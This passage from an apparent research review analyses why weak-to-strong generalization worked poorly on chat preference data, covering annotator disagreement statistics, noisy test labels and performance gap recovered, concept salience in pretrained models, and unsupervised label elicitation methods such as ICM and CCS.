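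The confidence loss's failure on OpenAI's chat data could mean that copying was not the main problem, so discouraging it achieved little. But the loss can also fail when copying is the whole problem, because a student that has already adopted the supervisor's answers becomes more confident in them. When the researchers wrote the weak label into the prompt, the loss raised the mean PGR only from 0.002 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108. The median threshold probably did not cause the failure on the chat data, since the two replies are put in random order and the preferred one comes first about half the time.

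In either case, the chat students' initial predictions were not good enough to reinforce. Even at their best point in training, the students had typically recovered only about 15% of the gap. The confidence loss also made results worse when Lang, Huang and Li used it on BoolQ, perhaps for the same reason, although BoolQ questions have definite answers.

Another approach is to train only on the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried this with the top 5% to 20% of items in each class. On language and chess, it helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate but not once they reached 70% to 80%. A supervisor that favors longer replies may be most confident when one reply is much longer than the other, so keeping its most confident labels could make the shortcut even easier to learn.

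The confidence loss can work on preference pairs when models already predict the labels well. Yao and colleagues found that it modestly improved results on their harmlessness data, where the GPT-2 models were more than 90% accurate. They did not test it on their helpfulness data, where the same models were only about 64% to 71% accurate, much closer to the range in the 2023 chat experiments.

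## Disagreement among annotators and what counts as the right answer

A supervisor can make random or systematic errors only if there is a right answer, and a preference pair may not have one. If readers of the goldfish poems have different tastes, there is no right answer for the student to recover from their labels. By contrast, most people who have studied the Coriolis effect will give the same answer to the question about global winds.

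Disagreement among annotators may be the most intuitive explanation of the 2023 contrast. For this explanation to hold, people must disagree more about preferences than about benchmark questions, and their disagreement must lower the PGR, not just the accuracy of every model.

### How often people agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues measured it among the contractors who compared replies for OpenAI. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its crowd workers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers judged helpfulness and safety separately, or gave one overall preference. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 judges, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' replies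 to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test.

Percentages are hard to compare when people have different numbers of options, so many researchers use Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. For a choice between two equally common options, 73% agreement gives a κ of 0.46. For graded answers, a weighted version penalizes large differences more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports κ for two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, before any disagreements were removed. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports it for ratings of single replies, and its later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports it for preferences.

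Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people per item how likely one sentence is to be true given another, a task with supposedly objective answers. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, gives a rough figure for answers that people can check against a key.

| Data | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contractors | Labelers who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
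| OpenAI contractors | Labelers who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Researchers with crowd workers, about 320 pairs | About 63% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowd workers, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowd workers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowd workers, safety only | 66.5% |
| MT-Bench, first replies | Two random judges, ties excluded | 81% |
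| MT-Bench, first replies | Two random judges, ties included (chance is 33%) | 63% |
| MultiPref | Four annotators per pair, graded preferences | κ = 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Preferences inferred from each annotator's two ratings | κ = 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences, after filtering | κ = 0.89 |
| HelpSteer2, first ratings | Helpfulness of one reply | κ = 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, first ratings | Correctness of one reply | κ = 0.472 |
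| Sentence inference | Ratings on a sliding scale | Mean rank correlation 0.48 |
| AMA-Bench | AI judge with human labels, 300 answers, answer key visible | 92.7% |

These figures depend heavily on the method. Including ties lowers the MT-Bench rate from 81% to 63% for the same judges. The HelpSteer3 figure is high partly because the dataset includes only the three closest annotations for each pair and excludes pairs where even those were far apart.

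Agreement also depends on the choice of pairs. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in quality between the two chatbots grew, so a dataset full of close calls will look more subjective than one with obvious winners. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their reward models were several percent less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set.

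HelpSteer2 provides the cleanest comparison between facts and preferences, since the same annotators rated the same replies for correctness and helpfulness on the same scale. They agreed with each other no more about correctness than about helpfulness. However, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.94 in the final data, so an annotator's overall impression may have influenced both.

The AMA-Bench figure is much higher, but it compares an AI judge with people, and checking an answer against a key is easier than working out what is true. Without a key, people often disagree about facts as well, so low agreement doesn't show that a question has no right answer. The workers who labeled photographs for Wei and colleagues were each wrong about 18% of the time, so two of them would have agreed on only about 68% of the photographs if their errors had been independent.

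### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets of chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the unfiltered HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other.

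The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
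| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, which could fairly mean describing itself as a reliable server, as one reply does, or displaying a command prompt and waiting, as the other does.

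The category "errors in a reply" covers replies with flaws that some annotators may have missed and others judged less serious, so even a disagreement in this category does not mean that an annotator made a mistake. The percentages are rough because classifying disagreements is itself a matter of judgment. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (κ) was just under 0.6.

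The results for length complicate the explanation based on copied errors. Annotators disagree about length, so an apparent bias in the pooled labels may be the majority's preference.

Other disagreements come from how researchers define the task. Workers for *Safe RLHF* agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, presumably because an overall preference also requires each person to weigh one against the other. Anthropic largely let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

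Annotators' knowledge and effort also matter. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 online workers assessed 900 replies. When the workers and an AI judge disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the AI. They suspected that the workers knew too little about some subjects or spent too little time on them. In these cases, the workers may well have missed a better answer.

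### Lasting disagreement on language tasks

Sentence inference is a useful comparison because researchers usually treat its labels as correct or incorrect, and the 2023 benchmarks included tasks of this kind. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets. In one pair, the first sentence describes three dogs on a sidewalk and the second says there is more than one dog. In another, historical heritage is "very much the theme" at a place called Ichidani, and the question is whether it follows that Ichidani's heritage is important. The original dataset labels this a valid inference, but a careful reader could hesitate.

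The raters scored each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable items, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They held out ten ratings per pair and tried to predict them from the rest, once with a single bell curve and once with a mixture that could have several peaks. If everyone were aiming at the same answer with some error, one would expect a single peak.

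A mixture with one peak was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. When the mixture had more than one peak, it usually predicted the held-out ratings better, so the extra peaks reflected real groups of opinion rather than chance. The disagreement also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or gave raters more context. Plank (2022) cites the study in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* as evidence of plausible variation in at least 20% of the study's data.

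Plank uses "human label variation" for disagreement that remains when annotators give their best judgment, and "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. A single correct label makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of Italy?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". Many language benchmarks fall between the two.

This weakens the claim that disagreement separates the 2023 benchmarks from chat preferences. Annotators disagree on some of the benchmarks too, and EleutherAI's student models still beat their supervisors on all five judgment-based datasets where there was a gap to recover. Weak-to-strong generalization can occur despite disagreement, although contested items may be more common in chat data.

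### When the majority label misleads

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when a reward model learns from people who want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is not available to the model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had.

In one example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from high school students. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but most of the company's users come from richer families and prefer other information. Suppose 60% of users value reply A, which leaves out the grant, at 1.0 and reply B, which explains it, at 0.9. The other 40% need the money, so they value B at 1.0 and A at 0.

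A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a majority vote favors it. But its average value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94. A reward model trained only on this pair would score A higher by about 0.41, the difference that gives a 60% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. More labels would not help, because each one records which reply a student prefers but not by how much.

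Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. But they show that ordinary training recovers it if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every reply, and if that distribution meets mild conditions on its shape. The college example breaks the same-distribution condition because opinions about A vary far more than opinions about B.

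With more than two replies, a reward model may not follow the majority on every pair. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and equally frequent pairs, it ranks replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average chance of beating each of the others. Suppose that 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C always, so its count is 0.7. C's count is 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although 60% of people prefer A.

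The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although 60% of people would choose A. Its ranking matches 67% of individual choices, whereas the ranking A, B, C would match 73%. The same mismatch could occur in the 2023 chat data, which included several replies to each message, but it would affect both the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling.

Mixing criteria can make a reward model less accurate. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on these plus its harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which was which. Accuracy on helpfulness was 72.6% for the first model and 68.2% for the second. They also trained models that predict a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the reply accounted for 89% of the variation in value with the helpfulness data alone, but only 53% with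 the combined data. OpenAI's chat data was also a mixture of datasets, which may have lowered its ceiling in the same way.

However, a misleading majority does not by itself lower the PGR. If the reference label favors A, the student gets credit for choosing A, regardless of the average value. The PGR would fall if a strong student tended to choose B for good reasons and the test counted those choices as errors.

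Something similar may happen on Anthropic's data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model before and after training on this data. On 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the reply people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Some of the human labels may be wrong, or the two models may share a bias, and this comparison cannot show which.

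### Noisy test labels and the PGR

Disagreement also affects the labels used for testing. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is a and that each test label is wrong with probability η, independently of the item and the model's answer. The model gets credit when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a

If the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 90% and η is 0.25, their measured accuracies are 60%, 62.5% and 70%. The true PGR is 5/20 = 0.25, and the measured PGR is 2.5/10, also 0.25. Subtracting one accuracy from another removes the η added to each, and the division cancels the factor (1 − 2η).

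Random errors in the test labels therefore make preference tasks look harder for every model. They don't bias the PGR, but they do make it less precise. Here the gap shrinks by half while the sampling error stays about the same, so researchers need about four times as many test items to get the same precision.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect in 2023 by setting η to 16%, the error rate estimated earlier from agreement among the labelers for Ouyang and colleagues. A perfect model would then score 84%. Measured accuracies of 60% and 72% would correspond to true accuracies of about 65% and 82%. The true gap would be about 18 points instead of 12, but a PGR of 10% would not change.

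The cancellation fails when some items are much more contested than others. Suppose half the test pairs are clear, with no wrong labels, and half are contested, with η = 0.4. The supervisor is right on 70% of each half. The student gains 10 points over the supervisor on the contested half only, while the ceiling gains 20 points on each half.

| | Clear half | Contested half, true | Contested half, measured | All pairs, true | All pairs, measured |
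|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 70% | 54% | 70% | 62% |
| Student | 70% | 80% | 56% | 75% | 63% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 90% | 58% | 90% | 74% |

The true PGR is 5/20 = 0.25, but the measured one is 1/12, or about 0.08. The test labels hide most of the student's progress and only about half of the ceiling's advantage over both halves combined takes the same kind of loss. If the student's gain were on the clear half instead, the measured PGR would be 5/12, or about 0.42. In general, the measured PGR is an average of the PGRs on each kind of item, weighted by

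share of items × (1 − 2η) × ceiling's true gain over the supervisor

Noisier items count for less, so the direction of the bias depends on where the student improves.

The reliability of preference labels seems to vary widely. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel Anthropic's held-out pairs. Its labels matched the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the team's reward models scored the human's choice furthest above the alternative, but on only 54.4% of pairs where the models scored the two responses almost equally.

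Even so, uneven noise as large as in the example could not explain all of the 2023 contrast. Suppose the student closed the whole gap on the contested half and none on the clear half. Its true PGR would be 50%, similar to the better benchmark results, but its measured PGR would be about 17%. That is still above the 10% typical of chat preferences, and real students are unlikely to improve only on contested pairs. Uneven noise would have a larger effect if more pairs were contested or if their labels were closer to random.

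"True accuracy" may also be meaningless when annotators disagree about a pair because their tastes differ. The calculation still works if "true" means the majority's choice, but then it measures how well a student predicts that choice.

Researchers could check for this bias by reporting the PGR separately for pairs with high and low agreement. MultiPref would suit this because it has four labels per pair. The accuracies reported by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap between small and large models on MultiPref would be narrow. Their own reward model, with 8 billion parameters, matched individual annotators' labels 66.3% of the time, while two ready-made models with 27 and 70 billion parameters matched them 65.1% and 63.8% of the time. The larger models were trained on other data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

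### Conventions of one annotator pool

The ceiling model may have an advantage on preferences that it lacks on science questions, because it trains on reference labels from the same group of people who label the test set and can learn their conventions along with any wider notion of quality. The supervisor also trains on such labels, but it may be too weak to learn the subtler conventions, and then its labels won't convey them to the student. The student can use its pretraining to fill gaps in the supervisor's science, but it can't learn from pretraining that one company's annotators mark down code without comments.

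This is an inference from how the experiments work, not an established finding. If so, the student cannot recover part of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61.2% and the ceiling 72%, for a PGR of 10%. If conventions accounted for 6 of the ceiling's 12 extra points, the student would have recovered 20% of the rest. For the student to have recovered 50% of the rest, conventions would have to account for 9.6 of the 12 points, which seems like too many.

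Annotator groups have conventions. The HelpSteer3 guidelines for annotating code included considering whether it had enough comments and followed established styles. One company supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding requests, and another supplied those for languages other than English. The first group tended to say that one reply was clearly better, while the second more often called the replies nearly equal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, though the multilingual requests may also have been easier.

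Instructions also influence the reasons people give for their preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 90.1% of annotators' written justifications mentioned qualities related to those in the guidelines, while 5.9% mentioned other matters of style. Instructions can also change within a project. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reply that helped with a harmful request could therefore be preferred under the first instructions but not under the second.

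Some evidence suggests that conventions are a minor factor. The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues were only about 3 points less accurate on labelers whose choices were not in the training data, although those labelers had probably worked from the same instructions. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowd workers' choices, agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, so it had evidently learned something that both groups valued.

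To test directly whether conventions matter, researchers could have two groups of annotators label the same pairs under different guidelines. They would train the supervisor and the ceiling on one group's labels, then test the supervisor, student and ceiling on the other's. If conventions matter, the ceiling's lead over the supervisor should shrink by a larger fraction than the student's lead, so the PGR should rise. Researchers could also put the first group's guidelines in the student's prompt. If this raised the PGR on that group's own labels, it would suggest that the student had the necessary ability but lacked information about the guidelines.

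### Majority votes and expert labels

One could object that disagreement is a flaw of cheap labels, and that enough annotators, or better ones, would restore a usable target. If each annotator independently has an 84% chance of picking the right reply, a majority of three will be right 93% of the time.

Voting helps much less when opinion is split. If 60% of people prefer one poem, a panel of three will choose it by majority vote only 65% of the time, and even a panel of 51 will choose the other poem about 7% of the time. A large enough panel gives a stable answer, but only to the question of which poem most people choose. A student model could still learn to predict that choice, so researchers can use it to measure performance gap recovered (PGR).

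Averaging can also reveal a pattern that individual labels obscure, and a model can match the group's average better than a typical member does. *HumanAgencyBench* uses Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. Individual workers had an α of only 0.32 with the average score of the other workers, while OpenAI's o3 model had an α of 0.58 with the average human score.

Whether a majority vote is appropriate depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may stand in for the developers and try to choose as the developers would. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public and have the authority to decide how a chatbot should behave.

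When annotators stand in for the developers, the right answer is the one the developers would choose, even for the goldfish poems. Disagreement is a sign of error, as it is when annotators judge a fact. But when annotators provide evidence about a community's views, Coyne argues, disagreement is part of what the developers are trying to measure. The share of people on each side is a better label than the majority's choice alone. When annotators act as representatives, majority rule needs a moral justification as well as a statistical one. Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and treating each according to its purpose. For example, experts could check the facts in a reply while a representative group judges how offensive it is.

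Expertise does not remove disagreement about chat replies. The MT-Bench judges were mostly graduate students, yet they disagreed on 19% of comparisons even when ties were excluded. HelpSteer3 required annotators to have relevant degrees for scientific requests and software engineering experience for code. Agreement (κ) was 0.89 for science and 0.90 for both code and general requests, but the filtering would have hidden most differences between these groups.

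Clearer guidelines and stricter selection can greatly increase agreement among annotators. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified how the rules applied to difficult cases, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three annotations of each reply that agreed most closely. The κ for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped replies on which annotators still differed widely. They and their vendor discarded about half the annotations in total. Some of these were careless, but others probably reflected sincere disagreement. The right answer is clearer in the remaining data partly because they include fewer subjective cases.

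If disagreement were the main reason for the low PGR in 2023, training on such data should bring it much closer to the benchmark results. Wen and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, but their baselines recovered only slightly more on chat than on mathematics, where people have far less reason to disagree. On both tasks, they recovered far less than students did on the 2023 benchmarks. A better test would use the same models and pairs and compare the PGR from single labels with the PGR from the majority of many labels. Random errors would leave the PGR about the same with either kind of label, so a large rise with majority labels would suggest a mismatch between individual labels and a target that most people share.

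## Whether the student already represents the concept being taught

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong generalization may depend on whether the concept being taught is already salient to the student. A student that has read about the Coriolis effect needs little from its supervisor beyond a sign that the task is to pick out true statements. A model that has read much of the internet may have a salient concept of truth, but a much less salient one of what OpenAI's labelers preferred. If so, weak labels would bring out what the student already knows on the benchmarks, but on chat preferences the student would have to rely almost entirely on the labels, including their mistakes.

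This would also explain why larger students on chat agreed less with their supervisors but did not recover more of the gap, a result that copying explains poorly. A student would behave this way if its concept of a good reply differed from the labelers'.

"Salient" has no agreed meaning, and Burns and colleagues listed how to define it well among their open questions. If the only evidence that truth is more salient than preference is that students learn it better from weak labels, the explanation is circular. To avoid this, researchers need to measure salience without any weak-to-strong training and then check whether the measure predicts the PGR.

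### Ways to measure salience

The simplest measure is zero-shot accuracy, or how often a pretrained model answers correctly without examples or further training. On seven of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues found that it was poor for most model sizes but much better for the largest. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to fine-tuned ones on many of the tasks. With five weakly labeled examples, they did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better. Five examples were therefore enough to identify these tasks, as the salience explanation predicts. Burns and colleagues did not report the same test for chat preferences.

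A low zero-shot score doesn't prove that the concept is missing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained Llama 3 models often did no better than guessing on three tests, although they did well after training on labels they had generated themselves. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) later reported that the prompts in that study ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy slightly, and accuracy with a few randomly labeled examples by more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same from behavior alone.

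Linear probes can find knowledge that a model's answers don't show. Burns and colleagues trained probes on a strong model's final activations and averaged the results over some of the language benchmarks. With correct labels, a probe on the pretrained model scored 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model scored 82%, so the activations did not represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with correct labels, the probe scored 78%, closing 60% of the gap between those two scores. It was also clearly more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers.

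Training on weak labels therefore made the truth easier to read from the student's activations, even though its answers still reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes. Even poor labels can raise salience in this sense, so pretraining alone does not determine it. The experiment covers only language tasks, and its procedure is not a usable training method because the last step needs correct labels.

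Researchers can also gauge how salient a concept is to a model by counting how many correct labels it takes to bring out what the model knows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) did this with MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. Training on 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. By this measure, the same concept is more salient to the larger model, although Mallen and Belrose describe the evidence as weak.

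They also tried to raise a task's salience by putting two weakly labeled examples in every prompt during fine-tuning. With at most 650 weak labels and no ground-truth labels, this raised the student's average accuracy on three benchmarks from about 70% to 75%. The quality of the labels in the prompt hardly mattered, so the examples probably helped by showing the model what sort of task it faced.

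Counting labels would be misleading for preferences without a correction for noise, because random errors raise the number needed however salient the concept is.

Donoway and colleagues measure the information that a model takes from its training labels in bits. They record the model's loss on each example just before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average loss on test items, and add up the differences:

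EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose a model's loss starts at 1 bit per label, as with guessing, and falls steadily to 0.3 bits. The excess over 0.3 bits per label adds up to about 35 bits if the fall takes 100 examples, and about 3,500 bits if it takes 10,000. A model that already has the concept should need few bits, although some of the early ones may reflect learning the answer format. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead, and reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

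Wen, Ankner and colleagues use mutual predictability, which scores a whole set of labels at once. The model sees every labeled example but one and gives a probability for the missing label. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities over all the examples:

P(D) = Σ log P(label i | item i, all the other labeled items)

In one illustration, two claims to be labeled are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. A model that represents the concept of harmlessness will assign a higher probability to the second claim being labeled true if the first is labeled true. A set of labels scores well if the model can infer a single concept behind all of them.

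These measures can rank facts and preferences in opposite orders. Shrivastava and colleagues put randomly labeled examples in the prompt, which show a model the task but give it no information about the answers. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, one randomly labeled example brought the model within one point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy reached at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Preferences therefore seem more salient than mathematics, although even correct examples in a prompt may teach a model little about preferences.

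An unsupervised linear probe suggests the reverse. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim and its negation get opposite, confident scores. It was 67% accurate on GSM8K but only 53% on Alpaca, even though the researchers reported the best layer and the better of the two possible directions, and used a larger model for Alpaca. Anyone who explains the 2023 contrast by salience therefore has to specify which measure of salience they mean.

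### Prior knowledge against the weak labels

In EleutherAI's Bayesian account of weak-to-strong generalization, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because the supervisor produced them, but the pretrained student gives the truth a higher prior probability. A toy model shows how long the prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

Suppose the student considers two accounts of the labels. On one account they follow the truth and are right 75% of the time. On the other they follow the supervisor's rule, which matches 95% of them. The average log-probability of a label is 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 = −0.56 if the student assumes the truth, and 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.20 if it assumes the rule. Each example therefore favors the rule by about 0.36 nats, a nat being a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. After n examples,

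log-odds of the truth over the rule = A − 0.36n

where A is the truth's advantage before training. An advantage of 1,000 nats lasts for about 2,750 examples, and one of 100 nats for about 275.

A can also be read as how much longer a description of the supervisor's rule has to be than a description of the truth, for a reader who already knows what the student knows. Prior odds of e^1000 to 1 are less implausible on this reading, because listing a small model's scattered gaps in science might take thousands of nats, whereas stating a rule like "prefer the longer reply" takes very few.

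A real student must also learn that the labels follow a pattern. Suppose it at first believes they are coin flips. Each example raises the log-odds of the truth over coin flips by 0.13 nats, and those of the rule by 0.49. If the truth starts 20 nats behind coin flips and the rule 120 nats behind, the truth becomes the most probable explanation after about 153 examples, and the rule overtakes it after about 275. If they start 40 and 50 nats behind, the rule becomes the most probable after about 101 examples, and the truth never does.

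A student in the first case would improve and then get worse, so stopping early would help a lot. In the second case, there would be no good time to stop. The language benchmarks and the chat data differed in roughly this way in 2023, when ideal early stopping helped much more on the benchmarks. The toy model can't distinguish between a preference concept that the student found unlikely and a supervisor's rule that it found easy, because only the difference between the two matters. To that extent, low salience and copied errors are the same explanation.

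The prior advantage lasts for more examples when the labels are more accurate. If 90% of the labels were correct and the rule still matched 95%, the rule would gain only 0.13 nats per example, so it would take about 7,900 examples to overcome an advantage of 1,000 nats.

The model is crude, since a real student can follow the truth on some items and the supervisor's rule on others. EleutherAI's own attempts to exploit the prior also mostly failed. It used trained students to relabel their training data, trained fresh copies on the new labels, and repeated the process. This should have kept the copies closer to the pretrained model's prior, but they did not consistently improve. EleutherAI points out that after many rounds a student might settle on whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function is related to the task. These tests used benchmarks where plain training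 already worked well, so they provide little evidence about chat.

### Training on the replies before the labels

Burns and colleagues tried to make the quality of replies more salient to the student before it saw any weak labels. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent their sentiment clearly. Burns and colleagues similarly fine-tuned the student to predict the text of all the candidate replies in the ChatGPT comparison data, including those that labelers had ranked last, but left out the rankings. They call this step generative fine-tuning. The student then trained on the weak preference labels as usual.

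The extra step raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers also gave the strong ceiling this training, which made it more accurate, so the rise does not come from comparing an improved student with a ceiling that lacked the training. With ideal early stopping as well, the PGR reached 30% to 40%, competitive with the results on the language benchmarks and chess.

Training the student to predict the text of the replies worked better than any other method tried on chat, and it used no extra information about which replies people had preferred. This result is the most direct evidence that salience matters for preferences. If errors in the weak labels had caused the whole shortfall, this training should not have helped so much.

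But the student may have been able to infer part of the answer from the text of the replies. People or stronger models had written some of them, and a student that learns to predict such text learns what a capable writer's reply looks like. It could then score a reply by its resemblance to that writing, and those scores would often agree with the labelers' judgments. Burns and colleagues compare this to benchmark answers leaking into pretraining data. They suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only, but leave that for later work.

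The improvement may also have had little to do with preferences. The students were base models that had not been trained for conversation, and predicting replies could have made them better at any task involving dialogue. To check this, researchers could train the student on the same number of conversations from an unrelated source. If the PGR rose as much, the improvement came mainly from training on the dialogue format.

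### Learning without any labels

If a concept is salient enough to a model, the model should be able to find it without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for the labels that a pretrained model can best predict from one another.

The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, labeled at random. At each step it picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers more likely in light of the others. It then repairs contradictions, since two different answers to one problem can't both be right, and reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B. It keeps the new label if the total score goes up. If the score goes down, it sometimes keeps the label anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on. The score is

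U = α × P(D) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every item, because such a set is perfectly predictable.

The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the labels it had found. The table also shows the results of CCS and of training on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions. The reference answers for Alpaca's test pairs are the majority choice of four people, but its training pairs have only one human label each.

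| Source of the training labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 92.0% | 78.1% | – |
| One human label per pair | – | – | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| ICM, no outside labels | 90.9% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| CCS, no outside labels | 63.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

On the two factual tests, ICM came within about a point of training on the correct labels, and on preferences it beat training on the human labels. So a large pretrained model already represents what makes a reply helpful and harmless, and this representation matches the majority's choices at least as well as what the model can learn from 2,048 individual judgments. This counts against the claim that preferences in general are not salient.

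The researchers also trained a reward model from Claude Sonnet 4 on 5,000 unlabeled pairs, then used it to train an assistant. A reward model from Anthropic's production system rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with the company's human labels. The new assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. Human labels therefore added least on chat, where the 2023 weak-to-strong results had been worst. The success also makes it more likely that the weak preference margins Anthropic later found in this model came from how the researchers questioned it.

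The errors in ICM's labels were also less harmful than random ones. The researchers randomly flipped correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's. The model did worse with these labels in its prompt than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. Random errors also have little chance to average out in a prompt with at most a few hundred examples.

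Shrivastava and colleagues give several reasons for caution. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, and other researchers told them of similar problems. On TruthfulQA, the consistency check leaked information because it used the reference labels to decide which answers had to match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The reference labels mark London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong, so the check forced the method to give all four the same label, and a model that was confident about one of them didn't need to judge the other three.

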